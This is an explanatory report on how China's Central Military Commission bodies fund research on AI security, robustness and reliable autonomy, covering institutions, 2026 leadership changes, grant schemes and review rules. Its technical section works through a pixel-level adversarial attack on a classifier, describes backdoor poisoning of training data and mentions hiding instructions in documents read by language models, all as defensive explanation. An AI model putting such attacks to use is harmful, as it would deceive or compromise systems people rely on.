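# How China's Central Military Commission funds research on AI security, robustness and reliable autonomy

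## Which Chinese military bodies fund research, and what do they mean by AI security?

The Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Xi Jinping, commands China's armed forces. Formally it is two commissions, one belonging to the Communist Party and one to the state, which normally have the same members. The departments under it run the military from day to day, and two of them pay universities, institutes and companies for research. The Science and Technology Commission (军委科技委) is responsible for defense science and frontier technology. The Equipment Development Department (装备发展部) plans and oversees weapons development and procurement.

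Some of the research that Chinese military bodies fund concerns how artificial intelligence fails. A program that recognises vehicles in photographs can go wrong because an opponent has altered the scene, because somebody has tampered with the program, or because a camera has broken. An army that wants to put such programs into weapons has to deal with all three problems.

### Two heirs of one department

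Both bodies date from January 2016, when Xi broke up the old headquarters of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Four General Departments (Staff, Political, Logistics and Armament) had run the military until then, and each kept much of its information to itself. Kim, a lawyer who works largely from secondary literature, gives an example in *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*. In January 2011, China's new stealth fighter, the J-20, made its first flight while the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, was meeting President Hu Jintao in Beijing. When Gates brought it up, Hu seemed to be hearing of it for the first time. Kim also writes that monopolies and unregulated supplier relationships in the weapons sector had weakened the PLA's position as a customer. Xi replaced the four departments with fifteen bodies directly under the CMC, and the seven military regions with five theater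 commands.

The General Armament Department was the one that mattered for research. Its predecessor was the Commission of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND), which the CMC and the State Council, China's cabinet, had controlled jointly since 1982. In April 1998 the leadership split COSTIND's work, leaving the civilian part with the State Council and moving the military part to the new General Armament Department. A Science and Technology Committee moved there too, and the nuclear physicist Zhu Guangya was its first director in the new department. When the General Armament Department was broken up in 2016, the Equipment Development Department took over its planning and buying, and the committee became the Science and Technology Commission.

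When the committee got its new name, it also left the Armament Department, where it had advised the people who bought weapons. It and the body that buys weapons are now both first-level organs of the CMC, so neither takes orders from the other, and both answer to Xi through the CMC.

Their tasks differ in how far ahead they look. The Science and Technology Commission manages strategy for defense science, organises frontier research and promotes military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian technology and firms into military work. On paper it is small, with a general office, a strategy bureau and an innovation bureau. Commentators often compare it to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. Kim repeats the comparison but warns against taking it literally, because hardly any primary sources document the Commission's budget, staff or projects. The warning is fair, because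 although both organisations pursue early and uncertain technology, outsiders cannot check whether they work in similar ways internally.

The Equipment Development Department is much larger. It buys, or oversees the buying of, equipment ranging from beanbag rounds for riot control to Russian Su-35 fighters. The United States sanctioned the Department and its director in September 2018 for the Su-35 purchase. The Department also hosts the agency that runs China's crewed spaceflight and operates a public procurement website where private and state-owned firms can look for work. Two of its bureaus, the Research Commissioning Bureau and the Information Systems Bureau, have issued calls for pre-research, which invite bids on listed topics with targets and funding caps.

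So the Commission can fund an idea without a weapon in mind, while the Department has to support equipment plans. Their roles overlap, because the Department also funds work that a university scientist would call basic, and the Commission wants results that soldiers can eventually use.

### Three bodies that are easy to mistake for them

The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) grew out of the civilian half of the 1998 split. In March 2008 the government folded COSTIND into the new Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and gave it its present name. SASTIND regulates the defense industry by licensing arms makers and setting rules for the state-owned groups that build ships, missiles and aircraft. It also funds research through its own program, 国防基础科研 ("defense basic scientific research"), which the CMC does not run, despite the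 name. SASTIND answers to a ministry and the cabinet, while the two CMC bodies answer to the military leadership.

The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main civilian funder of basic research, awards grants by peer review across the sciences. It funds a great deal of academic work on the weaknesses of AI, so a grant's subject is weak evidence of who wanted the research. A computer scientist who studies manipulated images on a Foundation grant may have no military connection, or may also hold a military grant for nearly the same work.

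The third body, the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, is the hardest to tell apart because its name is almost identical to the military commission's. The party set it up in March 2023 to coordinate civilian ministries, institutes and industry. It makes and coordinates policy, and is not the source of the military grants. Its leader was not announced until June 2024, when the state news agency Xinhua gave Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang that title in an account of a speech to scientists, as Zheng reported in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Chinese newspapers call the party body 中央科技委 and the military one 军委科技委. Only the first two characters differ, "central" against "military commission", so an English translation that drops them makes the two indistinguishable. Kim warns that the English abbreviations are also easy to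 confuse.

### The leadership in 2026

Five men are publicly known to have headed either of the two CMC bodies since 2016. By the end of October 2026, the party had expelled three of them, the national legislature had removed a fourth, and the fifth had apparently lost his seat in a national academy.

Liu Guozhi directed the Science and Technology Commission from January 2016 until 2021. His successor was Zhao Xiaozhe, a vice admiral and systems engineer who had been a deputy director since June 2018. *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026), published by the business magazine Caixin on 18 August, reported that China's academies had dropped two successive heads of the Commission without any announcement. It describes Zhao as a former director whose profile the Chinese Academy of Engineering had removed from its roster. Judging by the order of directors,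 the other would be Liu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On 29 October 2026, the party's Central Committee confirmed Zhao's expulsion from the party for serious violations of discipline and law. The meeting's communique, Legal Daily's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), contains no charge against Liu and does not name a successor to Zhao.

The Equipment Development Department has had three directors. Zhang Youxia, the first, left in August 2017 and became vice chairman of the CMC. On 28 August 2026, China removed him and the chief of staff, Liu Zhenli, from the state commission. The commission once had seven members, and the removals left two active ones, including Xi, according to Reuters' *China removes two top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party leadership expelled both generals on 21 September, and the Central Committee confirmed the expulsions in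 October. Li Shangfu, who ran the Department from September 2017 to October 2022, became defense minister in March 2023 and lost that post seven months later. The Central Committee confirmed his expulsion in July 2024, according to The Standard's *Former ministers Qin Li removed from top body*.

Xu Xueqiang became the third director in October 2022, but his current status is unclear. On 26 June 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress removed him and five other officers from the legislature, according to Today.Az's *China removes 6 PLA officers, ex-financial regulator from national legislature* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. Reuters' *China strips generals, ex-financial regulator, politburo member of lawmaker posts* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee gave no reason and the defense ministry had no immediate comment. Deputies have some immunity from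 arrest, so losing a seat often comes before a prosecution in China. Yet Xu was not among the sixteen officers whose cases the Central Committee took up in October. He may still hold the directorship in name, or someone else may be doing the job.

An acting head would not be unusual. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (August 2026) cites observers who think acting or unconfirmed officers fill many senior military posts. The October meeting promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top governing body, and ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes him as the only general left on the CMC.

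The effect of all this on research funding is mostly guesswork. The official case against Zhang Youxia, in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), is about cliques, disloyalty and bribes for promotions, and does not mention research contracts. The leadership did not announce a reorganisation of either body alongside the expulsions. The purge also reached the defense industry's civilian overseers. In October the Central Committee dealt with Jin Zhuanglong, a former minister of industry and information technology, whose ministry is SASTIND's parent.

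### From basic research to a finished system

Chinese defense planners sort research by how close it is to a finished weapon. A program that finds military trucks in drone images can illustrate every stage.

Basic research (基础研究) aims to understand a problem or develop methods, without a particular weapon in mind. A mathematician might ask why tiny changes to a picture can flip a program's answer from "truck" to "no truck", and try to prove a limit on how large a change the program can tolerate. The result is a theorem or a paper, perhaps with code that the mathematician has tested on public collections of photographs.

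Pre-research (预研) is the technology work that comes before the development of a specific weapon or system. At this stage, an engineering team uses the mathematician's method to build a recogniser that works on infrared footage and despite haze, camouflage and decoys. It must run on a processor that is small enough and uses little enough power to fly on a drone. The funder sets numerical targets, such as a detection rate under given conditions. The team produces a demonstrator, but no decision has yet been made on whether a drone will carry it, or which one.

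System development (型号研制) begins with that decision. An arms maker fits the recogniser into a specific model of drone, with its own camera, weight limit and data link, and the military tests the whole aircraft before accepting it. A weakness found at this stage delays delivery, whereas at the earlier stages it would have been a research finding.

The first two stages overlap. Chinese usage counts some basic research with an application in mind as pre-research, so the mathematician's question could fall under either heading and get funding from either CMC body. The stages still help in judging what a grant proves. A military grant for a demonstrator is much stronger evidence of military interest than one for a theorem, which shows only that someone thought the subject worth knowing about.

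### Robustness, security and reliable autonomy

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep working correctly when someone manipulates its inputs or training data. The simplest example is an image classifier, a program that labels pictures.

Suppose the classifier computes a score $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$ for a picture with 10,000 pixels, where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_i$ come from training. A positive score means "truck". Suppose also that every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and that one picture of a truck scores $+1.5$.

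An attacker who knows the weights now changes each pixel by just 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, darkening it where the weight is positive and brightening it where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 2, to $-0.5$. The classifier no longer detects the truck, though a person would see the same picture as before.

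Random noise of the same strength does almost no harm because its ups and downs mostly cancel. It typically moves the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the change the attacker caused. A classifier can therefore pass every test with noisy pictures and still fail at the first deliberate attack. Modern neural networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but they respond to small changes in a picture enough like one for the same attack to work.

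The general definition follows from the example. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a picture with true label $y$, and $\varepsilon$ the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. The classifier is robust at $x$ if $f(x+\delta)=y$ for every change $\delta$ with $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. Its robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which that holds. The standard defense, adversarial training, has the program learn from the worst altered pictures that its trainers can find:

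$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\max_i|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the program's adjustable numbers and $L$ for the size of its error. The inner maximum represents the attacker trying to make the error as large as possible, and the outer minimum represents the trainer adjusting $\theta$ to reduce that error. A classifier that withstands every attack testers try may still fail against a better one later. Only a mathematical proof rules out every attack within the limit, and for large networks such proofs are hard to get and usually cover only small changes.

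Attackers outside the laboratory can rarely edit an image's pixels, but they can paint a pattern on a truck's roof. They can also act earlier, through a backdoor attack, by adding pictures to the training data in which every truck with a certain mark is labeled "bus". The trained program then works normally until someone paints that mark on a real truck.

AI security is broader than robustness. It means protecting AI systems from attack and misuse. A perfectly robust image recogniser could still be insecure if an attacker could copy it from a captured drone, reconstruct secret training pictures from its answers, or corrupt a software library it depends on. The typical attack on a language model is to hide instructions in a document it will read.

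Reliable autonomy is the ability of a self-directed machine to perform as intended despite faults, missing information and interference, whether or not anyone is attacking it. If the drone loses its satellite signal, for example, it has to find its way by comparing the ground below with a stored map, or recognise that it is lost and turn back. Its problem is much the same whether a mountain or an enemy jammer blocked the signal, which is why engineers often treat reliability and resistance to attack together. But the noise example shows that testing a system against chance disturbances gives very little assurance that it will withstand a deliberate attack.

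### How to read 安全 in a call

The everyday Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both safety, which concerns accidents and harm in general, and security, which concerns hostile people. In the October 2026 communique that Legal Daily reprinted, the Central Committee used it in 国家安全 (national security), 安全生产 (safety at work) and 食品药品安全 (food and medicine safety). Chinese readers can tell which meaning is intended from the neighbouring words.

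The other words in a research topic's title often don't show which meaning of *ānquán* is intended. A hypothetical topic called 智能系统安全, "*ānquán* of intelligent systems", could cover defenses against manipulated images, collision avoidance between drones, protection of onboard data, or ways of keeping a machine from acting against its operators' intentions, which is what many English speakers mean by AI safety. A translator has to choose between "safety" and "security", and an analyst who reads "AI safety research" in translation may conclude that the Chinese military worries about losing control of its machines, when the original topic was intrusion into a data link.

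In a call for weapons research, "security" is probably the better first guess, because the people who write such calls have opponents in mind. The technical targets are needed to confirm it. If bidders must keep the success rate of attacks low when the attacker's changes stay within a stated limit, the work is security. If they must meet a target for failures per flight hour, the work is safety or reliability, whatever the title.

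Two related terms are also ambiguous. 对抗 is the "adversarial" in "adversarial example", but it is also the military word for confrontation and countermeasures, as in electronic warfare, so 智能对抗 may mean a contest between AI-controlled forces that involves no adversarial examples. 自主 means "autonomous" when it describes a drone and "home-grown" when it describes a supply chain. The stock phrase 自主可控 refers to technology that China makes and controls itself, but it could be misread as "controllable autonomy". In Chinese procurement, 安全可靠, literally "secure and reliable", often means that the computer hardware and software must be domestic.

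Searching for the keyword 安全 in calls therefore returns topics on flight safety, network security and domestic chips, but misses robustness topics that use 鲁棒 (robust) or 可信 (trustworthy) instead.

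## What does the Science and Technology Commission fund, and how?

The Science and Technology Commission gives grants for basic research, pays for quick exploratory projects through a separate "special zone", and holds contests. It publishes little about these programs, so most of the public detail comes from notices that universities post for their own staff, from city governments that work with the Commission, and from two American analysts who studied its announcements in 2020 and 2021. The available information is therefore clearest for 2018 to 2022, and the funding terms may have changed since.

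### The Basic Strengthening Program

The Commission funds basic research with defense uses through the Basic Strengthening Program (基础加强计划), also known as the 173 Program. The program pays for large projects and also gives smaller grants, mainly to younger scientists, through a technical-field fund (技术领域基金).

The fund is easier to describe than the large projects because universities tell their staff about it. According to Nanchang Hangkong University's *各类科技项目信息指南* (2022), a guide to ten schemes for its researchers, the fund supports the exploration of new principles, concepts, methods and technologies, mainly in projects whose leaders are under 45. A "key project" gets 2 to 3 million yuan (about $300,000 to $450,000 at the time), and a "general project" gets up to 1 million yuan. Both can last up to three years. These amounts can support a small university team but are too small to cover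 building and testing a weapon.

Applicants choose from a list of research directions. The call that the guide summarises had 403, of which 19 were open, 295 were in class A and 89 were in class B. The guide does not define classes A and B, but they are presumably restricted, since the open directions are classed separately. If so, an outsider with the complete open call would see fewer than 5 percent of the directions.

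The guide gives a website where researchers can find the call for several of the other schemes, but for this fund it mentions only the university's research office, which forwards the call to staff. A scientist at an institution that receives no military calls would probably never hear that the fund was open. The guide doesn't cover the later steps, including who reviews applications and how many succeed. It also doesn't state whether companies may apply or when the program started.

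The guide has no entry for the large projects, so it gives no information about their budgets, length or selection. The fund's "key projects" are a poor indication of these, since they are the larger of its two types of small grant.

The fund's call includes artificial intelligence. The first of the fifteen fields in the guide's list is 军事智能, literally "military intelligence", which here means AI for military use, not spying. The list also includes target detection, advanced computing and software, and network information. The entry does not name AI security, robustness or trustworthy AI. That is weak evidence that the fund neglects them, because the entry gives only broad fields, and a project on manipulated images could fall under any of these four.

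Two programs run by other bodies have names confusingly similar to those of the Commission's programs. The Equipment Development Department has its own field fund (领域基金), with review rules in *“十三五”装备预研共用技术和领域基金项目立项评审工作规范* (2017). In June 2018 SASTIND, the civilian regulator of the defense industry, issued a call for a project to "strengthen the foundations" (强基) of that industry. SASTIND's *国防科技工业强基工程* (2018) places the call within the agency's own program for defense basic research and lists intelligent detection, recognition and autonomous control as one of six themes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, notes in *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry* that few public documents are so specific about the technologies the Chinese military wants. Mistaking the call for a Basic Strengthening call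 would therefore wrongly attribute an unusually open document on autonomy to the Commission.

### The Innovation Special Zone

The Innovation Special Zone (国防科技创新特区) is a funding line, not a place. Its name recalls the special economic zones, such as Shenzhen, where China tested market rules from 1980 before extending them to the rest of the country.

Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, wrote in The Diplomat that the Zone had been crucial since 2018 to the Commission's effort to bring civilian people and resources into defense research (*The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation*, 2020). He gives no founding date and says only that the Zone "appears to be" a funding program of the Commission's innovation bureau.

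In April 2020 the Zone began inviting proposals for "Spark Topics" (火花课题). Unlike applicants to the technical-field fund, these applicants chose their own subjects. Each idea had to be new, meet basic standards of research integrity and have disruptive potential, which meant that it could give China a lead in science and technology, had key military applications, or could revolutionise the way forces fight. An office in Beijing's Haidian district took proposals on a routine basis. Clay does not give the size or length of the grants, and AI security is not among the criteria he lists.

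The Commission also set up Rapid Response Teams to find commercial technology. *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (De La Bruyère, 2021) reports that the first team was set up in Shenzhen in 2018 and later ones in Chongqing and Dalian. The teams make monthly field visits to look for products with military uses, and arrange demonstrations for soldiers, companies and investors. They also publish requests for what the military needs, usually with a deadline of six to twelve months.

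De La Bruyère collected 57 such requests from April 2018 to April 2020. Almost two thirds date from the last four months, so the teams had either become much busier or begun to publish more. Of the 39 requests with a deadline, 29 allowed twelve months. Three from February 2020 were for the Covid-19 epidemic and allowed between 5 and 30 days. A large share of the requests are for plain hardware, such as a heat sink, an underwater connector and a deep-water motor, and a dozen concern drones that fly or swim.

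None of the 57 titles mentions AI security, robustness or trustworthy AI. The closest to reliable autonomy is a March 2020 request for technology, to be delivered within eight months, that lets a drone avoid obstacles quickly. Other requests are for programs that recognise targets at sea or identify people in the dark. Their technical requirements might include resistance to decoys or jamming, which a title would not show. De La Bruyère found few requests for advanced algorithms and software in general. She suggests that such work may be more secret, take longer than a year, or matter less to the teams. The first two explanations would apply to AI security in particular, because an opponent could learn from a request for a defense what the defender is worried about, and robust recognition is still an unsolved research problem.

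All three sources place the teams under the Commission, but they disagree about where. Clay puts a Rapid Response group, staffed by CMC personnel and Shenzhen officials, in charge of the whole Special Zone. De La Bruyère lists an expert group of the Special Zone as a separate partner of the teams, which is hard to reconcile with the teams running the Zone. The Nanchang guide attaches the team to the 173 Program. The guide is probably the least reliable on this point, because its entry is inconsistent. It first describes a team that takes applications all year and wants fast commercial solutions, then a fund that gives scientists up to three years to explore new principles. The compiler may have combined two schemes.

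### Contests and open days

De La Bruyère found six contests that the Rapid Response Teams organised between December 2018 and January 2020, four of them with the Special Zone's expert group. The first was for exoskeletons, powered frames that a person wears, and was planned to run for three years in twelve-month stages. The others were much narrower. Teams wrote programs to process satellite images, docked drones in mid-air, or set up a radio network across buildings, city blocks and underground passages. The organisers scored the radio teams on how well they transmitted video and voice, and with how much delay. De La Bruyère does not report any prize sums.

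The December 2019 contest comes closest to a test of robustness. Its organisers, including two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared programs for recognising ground targets on video of real, cluttered urban scenes. Such scenes are a harder test than clean laboratory pictures, but the contest's description does not mention anyone deliberately trying to fool the programs.

The stated aim of the "Ground Sentinel" contest of January 2020 was to advance "the AI security field". Here the phrase means using AI for surveillance, not protecting AI from attack. Entrants had to recognise faces, suspicious objects and dangerous behaviour in city footage, and the organisers gave priority to applicants who had already worked on ministry or provincial security systems. De La Bruyère does not mention AI security, robustness or trustworthy AI when describing the other five contests.

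On 12 September 2020 the Commission held an open day in Beijing to find ideas more directly. By then it had accepted 755 ideas from the public, online and by mail. According to Clay, 44 people from universities, research institutes and companies met the Commission's leaders, who told their offices what to follow up. The Commission preferred younger researchers and organisations outside the traditional arms industry. Intelligent military technology was one of its favoured subjects, but Clay does not mention AI security. Nobody signed contracts on the day, unlike at the US Air Force's "Pitch Day". Clay does not report how many of the 755 ideas received money. The Commission planned to repeat the event every month.

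Other bodies run similar schemes. Rapid Support (快速支持) started at about the same time as Spark Topics, but it belongs to the Equipment Development Department. Clay found it unclear whether the scheme was directly related to the Commission's work, though he took the timing as a sign of some coordination between the two bodies. CCID's *关于举办2026新域新质创新大赛的预通知* (2026) announced a contest with tracks for AI, quantum technology, and unmanned and counter-unmanned systems. CCID is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a civilian ministry that oversees the contest, and the city of Qingdao is a co-host. The notice went to seven universities with strong defense research, but a prize from this contest is not evidence of Commission funding.

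### Working with ministries and cities

The Commission has a small staff and no factories, so it relies on others to find companies and give them space to work. Shenzhen lent officials to the Rapid Response group, and the city party committee's military-civil fusion office published the group's introduction. Chongqing's science and technology bureau helped organise the radio contest.

Tianjin, a port city near Beijing with the rank of a province, wrote a plan for this sort of cooperation on "intelligent technologies" from 2018 to 2020. CSET, which summarised the plan in English, considers it among the most detailed of the many that Chinese local governments have published. By 2020 the city wanted a "collaborative innovation platform" serving six defense industries: space, aviation, nuclear, ships, weapons and military electronics. The civilian Ministry of Science and Technology and the Science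 and Technology Commission were to guide the work. Local companies would use the platform to bid for research and production contracts on PLA projects.

This guidance is the Commission's only role in CSET's summary, and nothing there indicates that the Commission would pay for the platform. The city expected to win central government subsidies, draw on its own Haihe Industry Fund, let qualified companies issue bonds, and "encourage" banks to help. The summary doesn't include a total for this funding. Most of the plan's direct military partners are research bodies, not the Commission. The city wanted to work with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences on AI, including intelligent operating systems and drones, and to link two military universities with institutes in its Binhai district.

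Tianjin wrote the plan partly to find customers for local products, including the Phytium processor, the Kylin operating system and the Rainbow drones. The long list of projects, which includes a brain-controlled sniper rifle, may therefore reflect what Tianjin's companies hoped to sell more than what the Commission had asked for. The plan is good evidence of how the Commission, a ministry and the city meant to divide the work, but weaker evidence of military demand.

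The summary does not mention AI security. Its security projects deal with hardware and authentication: trusted chips for phones, payment terminals and electricity meters, and a center for testing connected devices. The plan lists the chips as "independently controllable" technology, the stock phrase for components that China makes itself.

Civilian and military funders also try to avoid funding the same work twice, and they rely partly on applicants to prevent it. In its 2018 call, SASTIND told applicants to coordinate with civilian and military research programs and to apply through only one channel. A laboratory with several sponsors is therefore expected to divide its work among them, though different funders can still support related projects.

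### Is the Commission China's DARPA?

The DARPA label was first applied to another body, a steering committee for scientific research that was to work alongside the Science and Technology Commission. In July 2017, after a state television documentary, The Diplomat (2017) reported that China had set up the committee as a new agency modelled on DARPA, and that it would report directly to the CMC. *Is China Getting Ready to Create Its Very Own DARPA?*, in The National Interest, quotes the analyst Elsa Kania as saying that the PLA "seeks to draw upon Darpa's model". Her remark is about the PLA's ambitions and does not establish that either body works like DARPA.

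There is still a reasonable case for comparing the Commission with DARPA. Both sit near the top of a defense establishment and outside the offices that buy weapons, so neither has to justify every project by a current equipment plan. Through Spark Topics, the Commission asked for the kind of idea DARPA is known for, and both organisations have used contests to attract people who had never worked for the military. In 2020 Clay thought the Commission was trying to build a more open culture, but he wrote that it lacked DARPA's vision and research prowess.

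The argument against likening the Commission to DARPA is that the two make decisions differently. At DARPA, a program manager, who usually stays for three to five years, proposes a program, chooses the teams and can stop funding those that fall short. No published description of the Commission's funding shows an individual official with this freedom. The descriptions mention an expert group, small teams of military and city staff, and leaders who pass ideas down to their offices. Some officials may have wide discretion in practice, but nobody outside the Commission can name a program that one of them started or closed.

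The Commission's programs also differ in who chooses the research topic. The technical-field fund gives applicants a list of several hundred directions, and the Rapid Response Teams ask for specific products. Only the Spark Topics and the open day leave the subject to the proposer. Kim describes the Chinese military's weapons plans, which it draws up in cycles of 20, 10 and 5 years. The Commission's lists may well follow these plans, though no published call makes the connection explicit. De La Bruyère compares the Rapid Response Teams with a different American office, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. That office is the better match for the teams, but the technical-field fund looks more like an ordinary research council whose topics are mostly hidden.

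*Enlightenment of Disruptive Technological Innovation of DARPA*, a Chinese paper, is skeptical of copying DARPA. Many countries have imitated the agency's structure, but the paper argues that this is not the core of its success. It gives more weight to strategic vision, strong belief, little departmental self-interest, and DARPA's long struggle with its surroundings. It recommends a "special zone" outside the normal system of managing innovation. The Commission's Innovation Special Zone shares that name, but the Commission's own staff appear to run it with a city government, so it is unclear how far outside the normal system it is.

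How the Commission treats failure is the hardest point to judge. When DARPA held its first desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, none of them finished, and the agency held another race the next year. There is no comparable public record of a Commission project that failed and of what happened to its leader afterwards. A request for a working product within twelve months leaves little room for failure, while the technical-field fund leaves more because it allows three years for work on new principles. In the Nanchang guide, the entry for Rapid Support, the Equipment Development Department's scheme, is the most explicit about tolerating risk. The scheme is for original research with a high risk of failure and has no checkpoints partway through a project.

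## How does the Equipment Development Department choose and pay for pre-research?

The Equipment Development Department usually sets research topics before inviting bids. Its staff write numbered topics with technical targets and a funding cap, and panels of experts rank the bids. Much more is public about this procedure than about the Science and Technology Commission's. In April 2017 the Department's Research Commissioning Bureau issued review rules for two of the main kinds of pre-research, including the experts' score sheets.

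### The kinds of pre-research

Pre-research follows the schedule of China's five-year plans. The 2017 rules were for the thirteenth plan (2016 to 2020), and part of the work was meant to supply later plans with results ready for practical use. The bureau may have since changed the procedure for the fourteenth plan or the one that began in 2026.

The rules divide the work by technology readiness, measured on a nine-level scale from NASA. At level 3, a team has shown by experiment or calculation that an idea can work. At level 4 the parts work together in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked successfully in actual use.

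The field fund pays for applied basic research up to level 3, through small "general" projects and larger "key" ones. Shared technologies (共用技术) cover levels 4 to 6 and are meant for problems common to several kinds of equipment. For example, a drone, a missile and a patrol boat might all need a program that recognises targets through haze. The boundary between the two is loose in practice. A field-fund call of August 2018 included two naval topics that required level 4, one of them on ships capsizing in heavy seas.

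Joint funds involve a partner, and their grants vary widely in size. For the fund with the Ministry of Education, an undated application form posted by Southwest Jiaotong University fixes the grant for key projects at 5 million yuan over three years. A 2019 form from the Beijing Institute of Technology lists a one-year grant of 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) under the joint fund with CASIC, a state-owned missile maker, which would barely pay for a student and some computing time.

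Key laboratories also have their own funds for outside researchers. Nankai University, a civilian institution, posted the 2025 call of the 群体协同与自主国家级重点实验室, a national key laboratory that works on swarms and autonomy. The call offers at most 200,000 yuan per topic and expects reports, two papers and source code. It illustrates how such funds work but is weak evidence of who pays for them, since a laboratory can have several sponsors.

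The Department uses two further schemes to find ideas from outside the usual suppliers. Rapid Support, its funding line for risky research, has two stages, according to the Nanchang guide. The first gives 200,000 to 500,000 yuan, mainly to people under 40, to find out within a year whether a principle is sound. The second gives 1 to 2 million yuan for up to two more years. The other scheme, 慧眼行动 (roughly "Operation Discerning Eye"), funds existing inventions. It pays up to 2 million yuan to develop an invention further, or up to 10 million if the armed forces could use it within a year or two. The invention must not have been in an earlier competition for equipment research.

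Civilian universities can apply to most of these schemes, but often only for some topics. Under the 2017 rules, applicants need an official secrecy qualification only for classified topics, and it must match the topic's grade. The Education Ministry's key projects are graded 秘密, the lowest of China's three levels of state secret, so a university without the qualification presumably cannot apply for them. Work under the CASIC form may be no more sensitive than "internal", which is below all three levels.

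### From a need to an award

The least visible part of the process is how a military need becomes a research topic, because the 2017 rules cover only what happens once bids arrive. The published topics usually open with a need, such as letting soldiers in city fighting give commands without using their hands. Readers can't tell from the text whether somebody in the armed forces asked for that or a specialist who already had the technology suggested it.

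The Department then releases the topics it is willing to make public, mainly on the military procurement portal (全军武器装备采购信息网). Research projects first appeared there in August 2016. According to Xinhua's *China releases weaponry research project information* (2016), the Department's procurement bureau and the armament departments of the Army and Navy released more than 800 projects worth 3.7 billion yuan to encourage competition in a previously closed sector. That averages about 4.6 million yuan per project. Researchers at Nanchang Hangkong University can look up shared-technology topics on the portal themselves or wait for the university's research office to forward them.

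Each topic has a secrecy grade by the time bidders see it, but the 2017 rules do not cover who sets the grade or what criteria apply. Open and restricted topics can belong to the same piece of work. The open list for 2022 contains seven topics on equipment for soldiers and command posts, and all seven winners must help the leader of project 31511060401 test the combined system. That project is not on the list, either because it is classified or because the Department awarded it earlier, though there may be another reason.

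Applicants submit bids in person on a fixed date. Staff check the paperwork on the spot and reject any bid that exceeds the funding cap, lacks a seal or the right secrecy qualification, or has a title or number that differs from the one in the call. Because the title must match, applicants can choose their method but not their research question.

The bureau assembles a panel of usually nine to thirteen experts. At most half come from the Department's own specialist groups, and the rest come by random draw from a larger pool. Seven of the panel read every bid for a given topic without knowing who wrote it. If the text gives the applicant away, the bid fails. The experts score the two kinds of pre-research differently:

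| Criterion in the blind review | Shared technologies | Field fund |
|---|---|---|
| Research goals | 5 | 5 |
| Approach and feasibility | 25 | 25 |
| Originality | 25 | 30 |
| Contribution to basic theory | – | 20 |
| Technical targets | 10 | – |
| Schedule | 5 | – |
| Results and how to assess them | 10 | 5 |
| Military usefulness | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |

The bureau drops the highest and lowest of the seven scores and averages the other five, so one hostile reader cannot make a bid fail. A bid needs at least 55 points. For general field-fund projects, the blind ranking alone determines the awards. For shared technologies and key field-fund projects, up to twice as many bids as there are awards go on to a meeting, where the applicants present their plans and answer questions from the whole panel. Applicants see the list of experts beforehand and may ask for up to three to withdraw.

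The experts at the meeting score each bid out of 100, with the extra ten points for the team and its facilities. The bureau then adds five points if the bidder is a private company, and one point for each 5 percent by which any bidder's price is below the cap, up to four points. A private company that bids 20 percent below the cap therefore gains nine points, enough to beat a university that bids the full amount and scored eight points higher. If only one organisation applied for a topic and its bid passed at the meeting, the rules require a separate review of its budget. Finally, the bureau names the candidates and allows seven days for objections.

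The 2017 rules do not cover the contract or later stages, so the evidence for those stages is indirect. Applicants for an Education Ministry key project must submit targets that are "specific, clear and assessable" and a schedule with goals for each stage. Their budget has separate lines for tests, outside contractors and profit, and administration may take at most 5 percent. Rapid Support projects are exempt from price review and mid-term checks, which implies that ordinary projects normally face them. Officials examine the spending and results of Rapid Support projects at the end. The forms and rules do not specify how the Department pays in instalments, who carries out the final tests, or what happens to a team that misses a target.

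### A computer that tolerates its own flaws

Item 31511080101 is an example of a mid-sized project. It comes from the 2022 list of open topics, *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, posted by Zhejiang Gongshang University, a civilian institution. The list has no issuer's name on it, but the issuer is probably the Department, because the title refers to pre-research on "shared information systems", which points to the Department's Information Systems Bureau. The item codes don't confirm this, since their digits seem only to group topics by subject.

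The topic is a computing architecture with "built-in" security (内生安全). Programmers normally fix security flaws one at a time as people discover them. The item is based on the assumption that some flaws will never be found, and it requires a processor and an operating system that together stop attackers from exploiting them.

A buffer error is the classic case. Suppose a program sets aside room for 64 characters and an attacker sends 200. The surplus spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite the address of the program's next instruction, so the attacker can make the program jump to code of his choosing. A processor with a record of the program's permitted jumps could halt the program at any other jump, which would stop the attack even though the error remained. The item is a request for research along these lines, including limits on the states a program may enter and the monitoring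 of individual instructions.

The winner must test the design on at least three types of application and show that it withstands at least seven kinds of flaw, including buffer errors, code injection and information leaks. The applications must run without changes to their source code, which matters because a military with thousands of existing programs could not rewrite them all. The design may not rely on running the same job on several differently built systems and comparing the results, a common but expensive way to catch intrusions. It must also support a Chinese or open instruction set, the basic commands that a processor understands.

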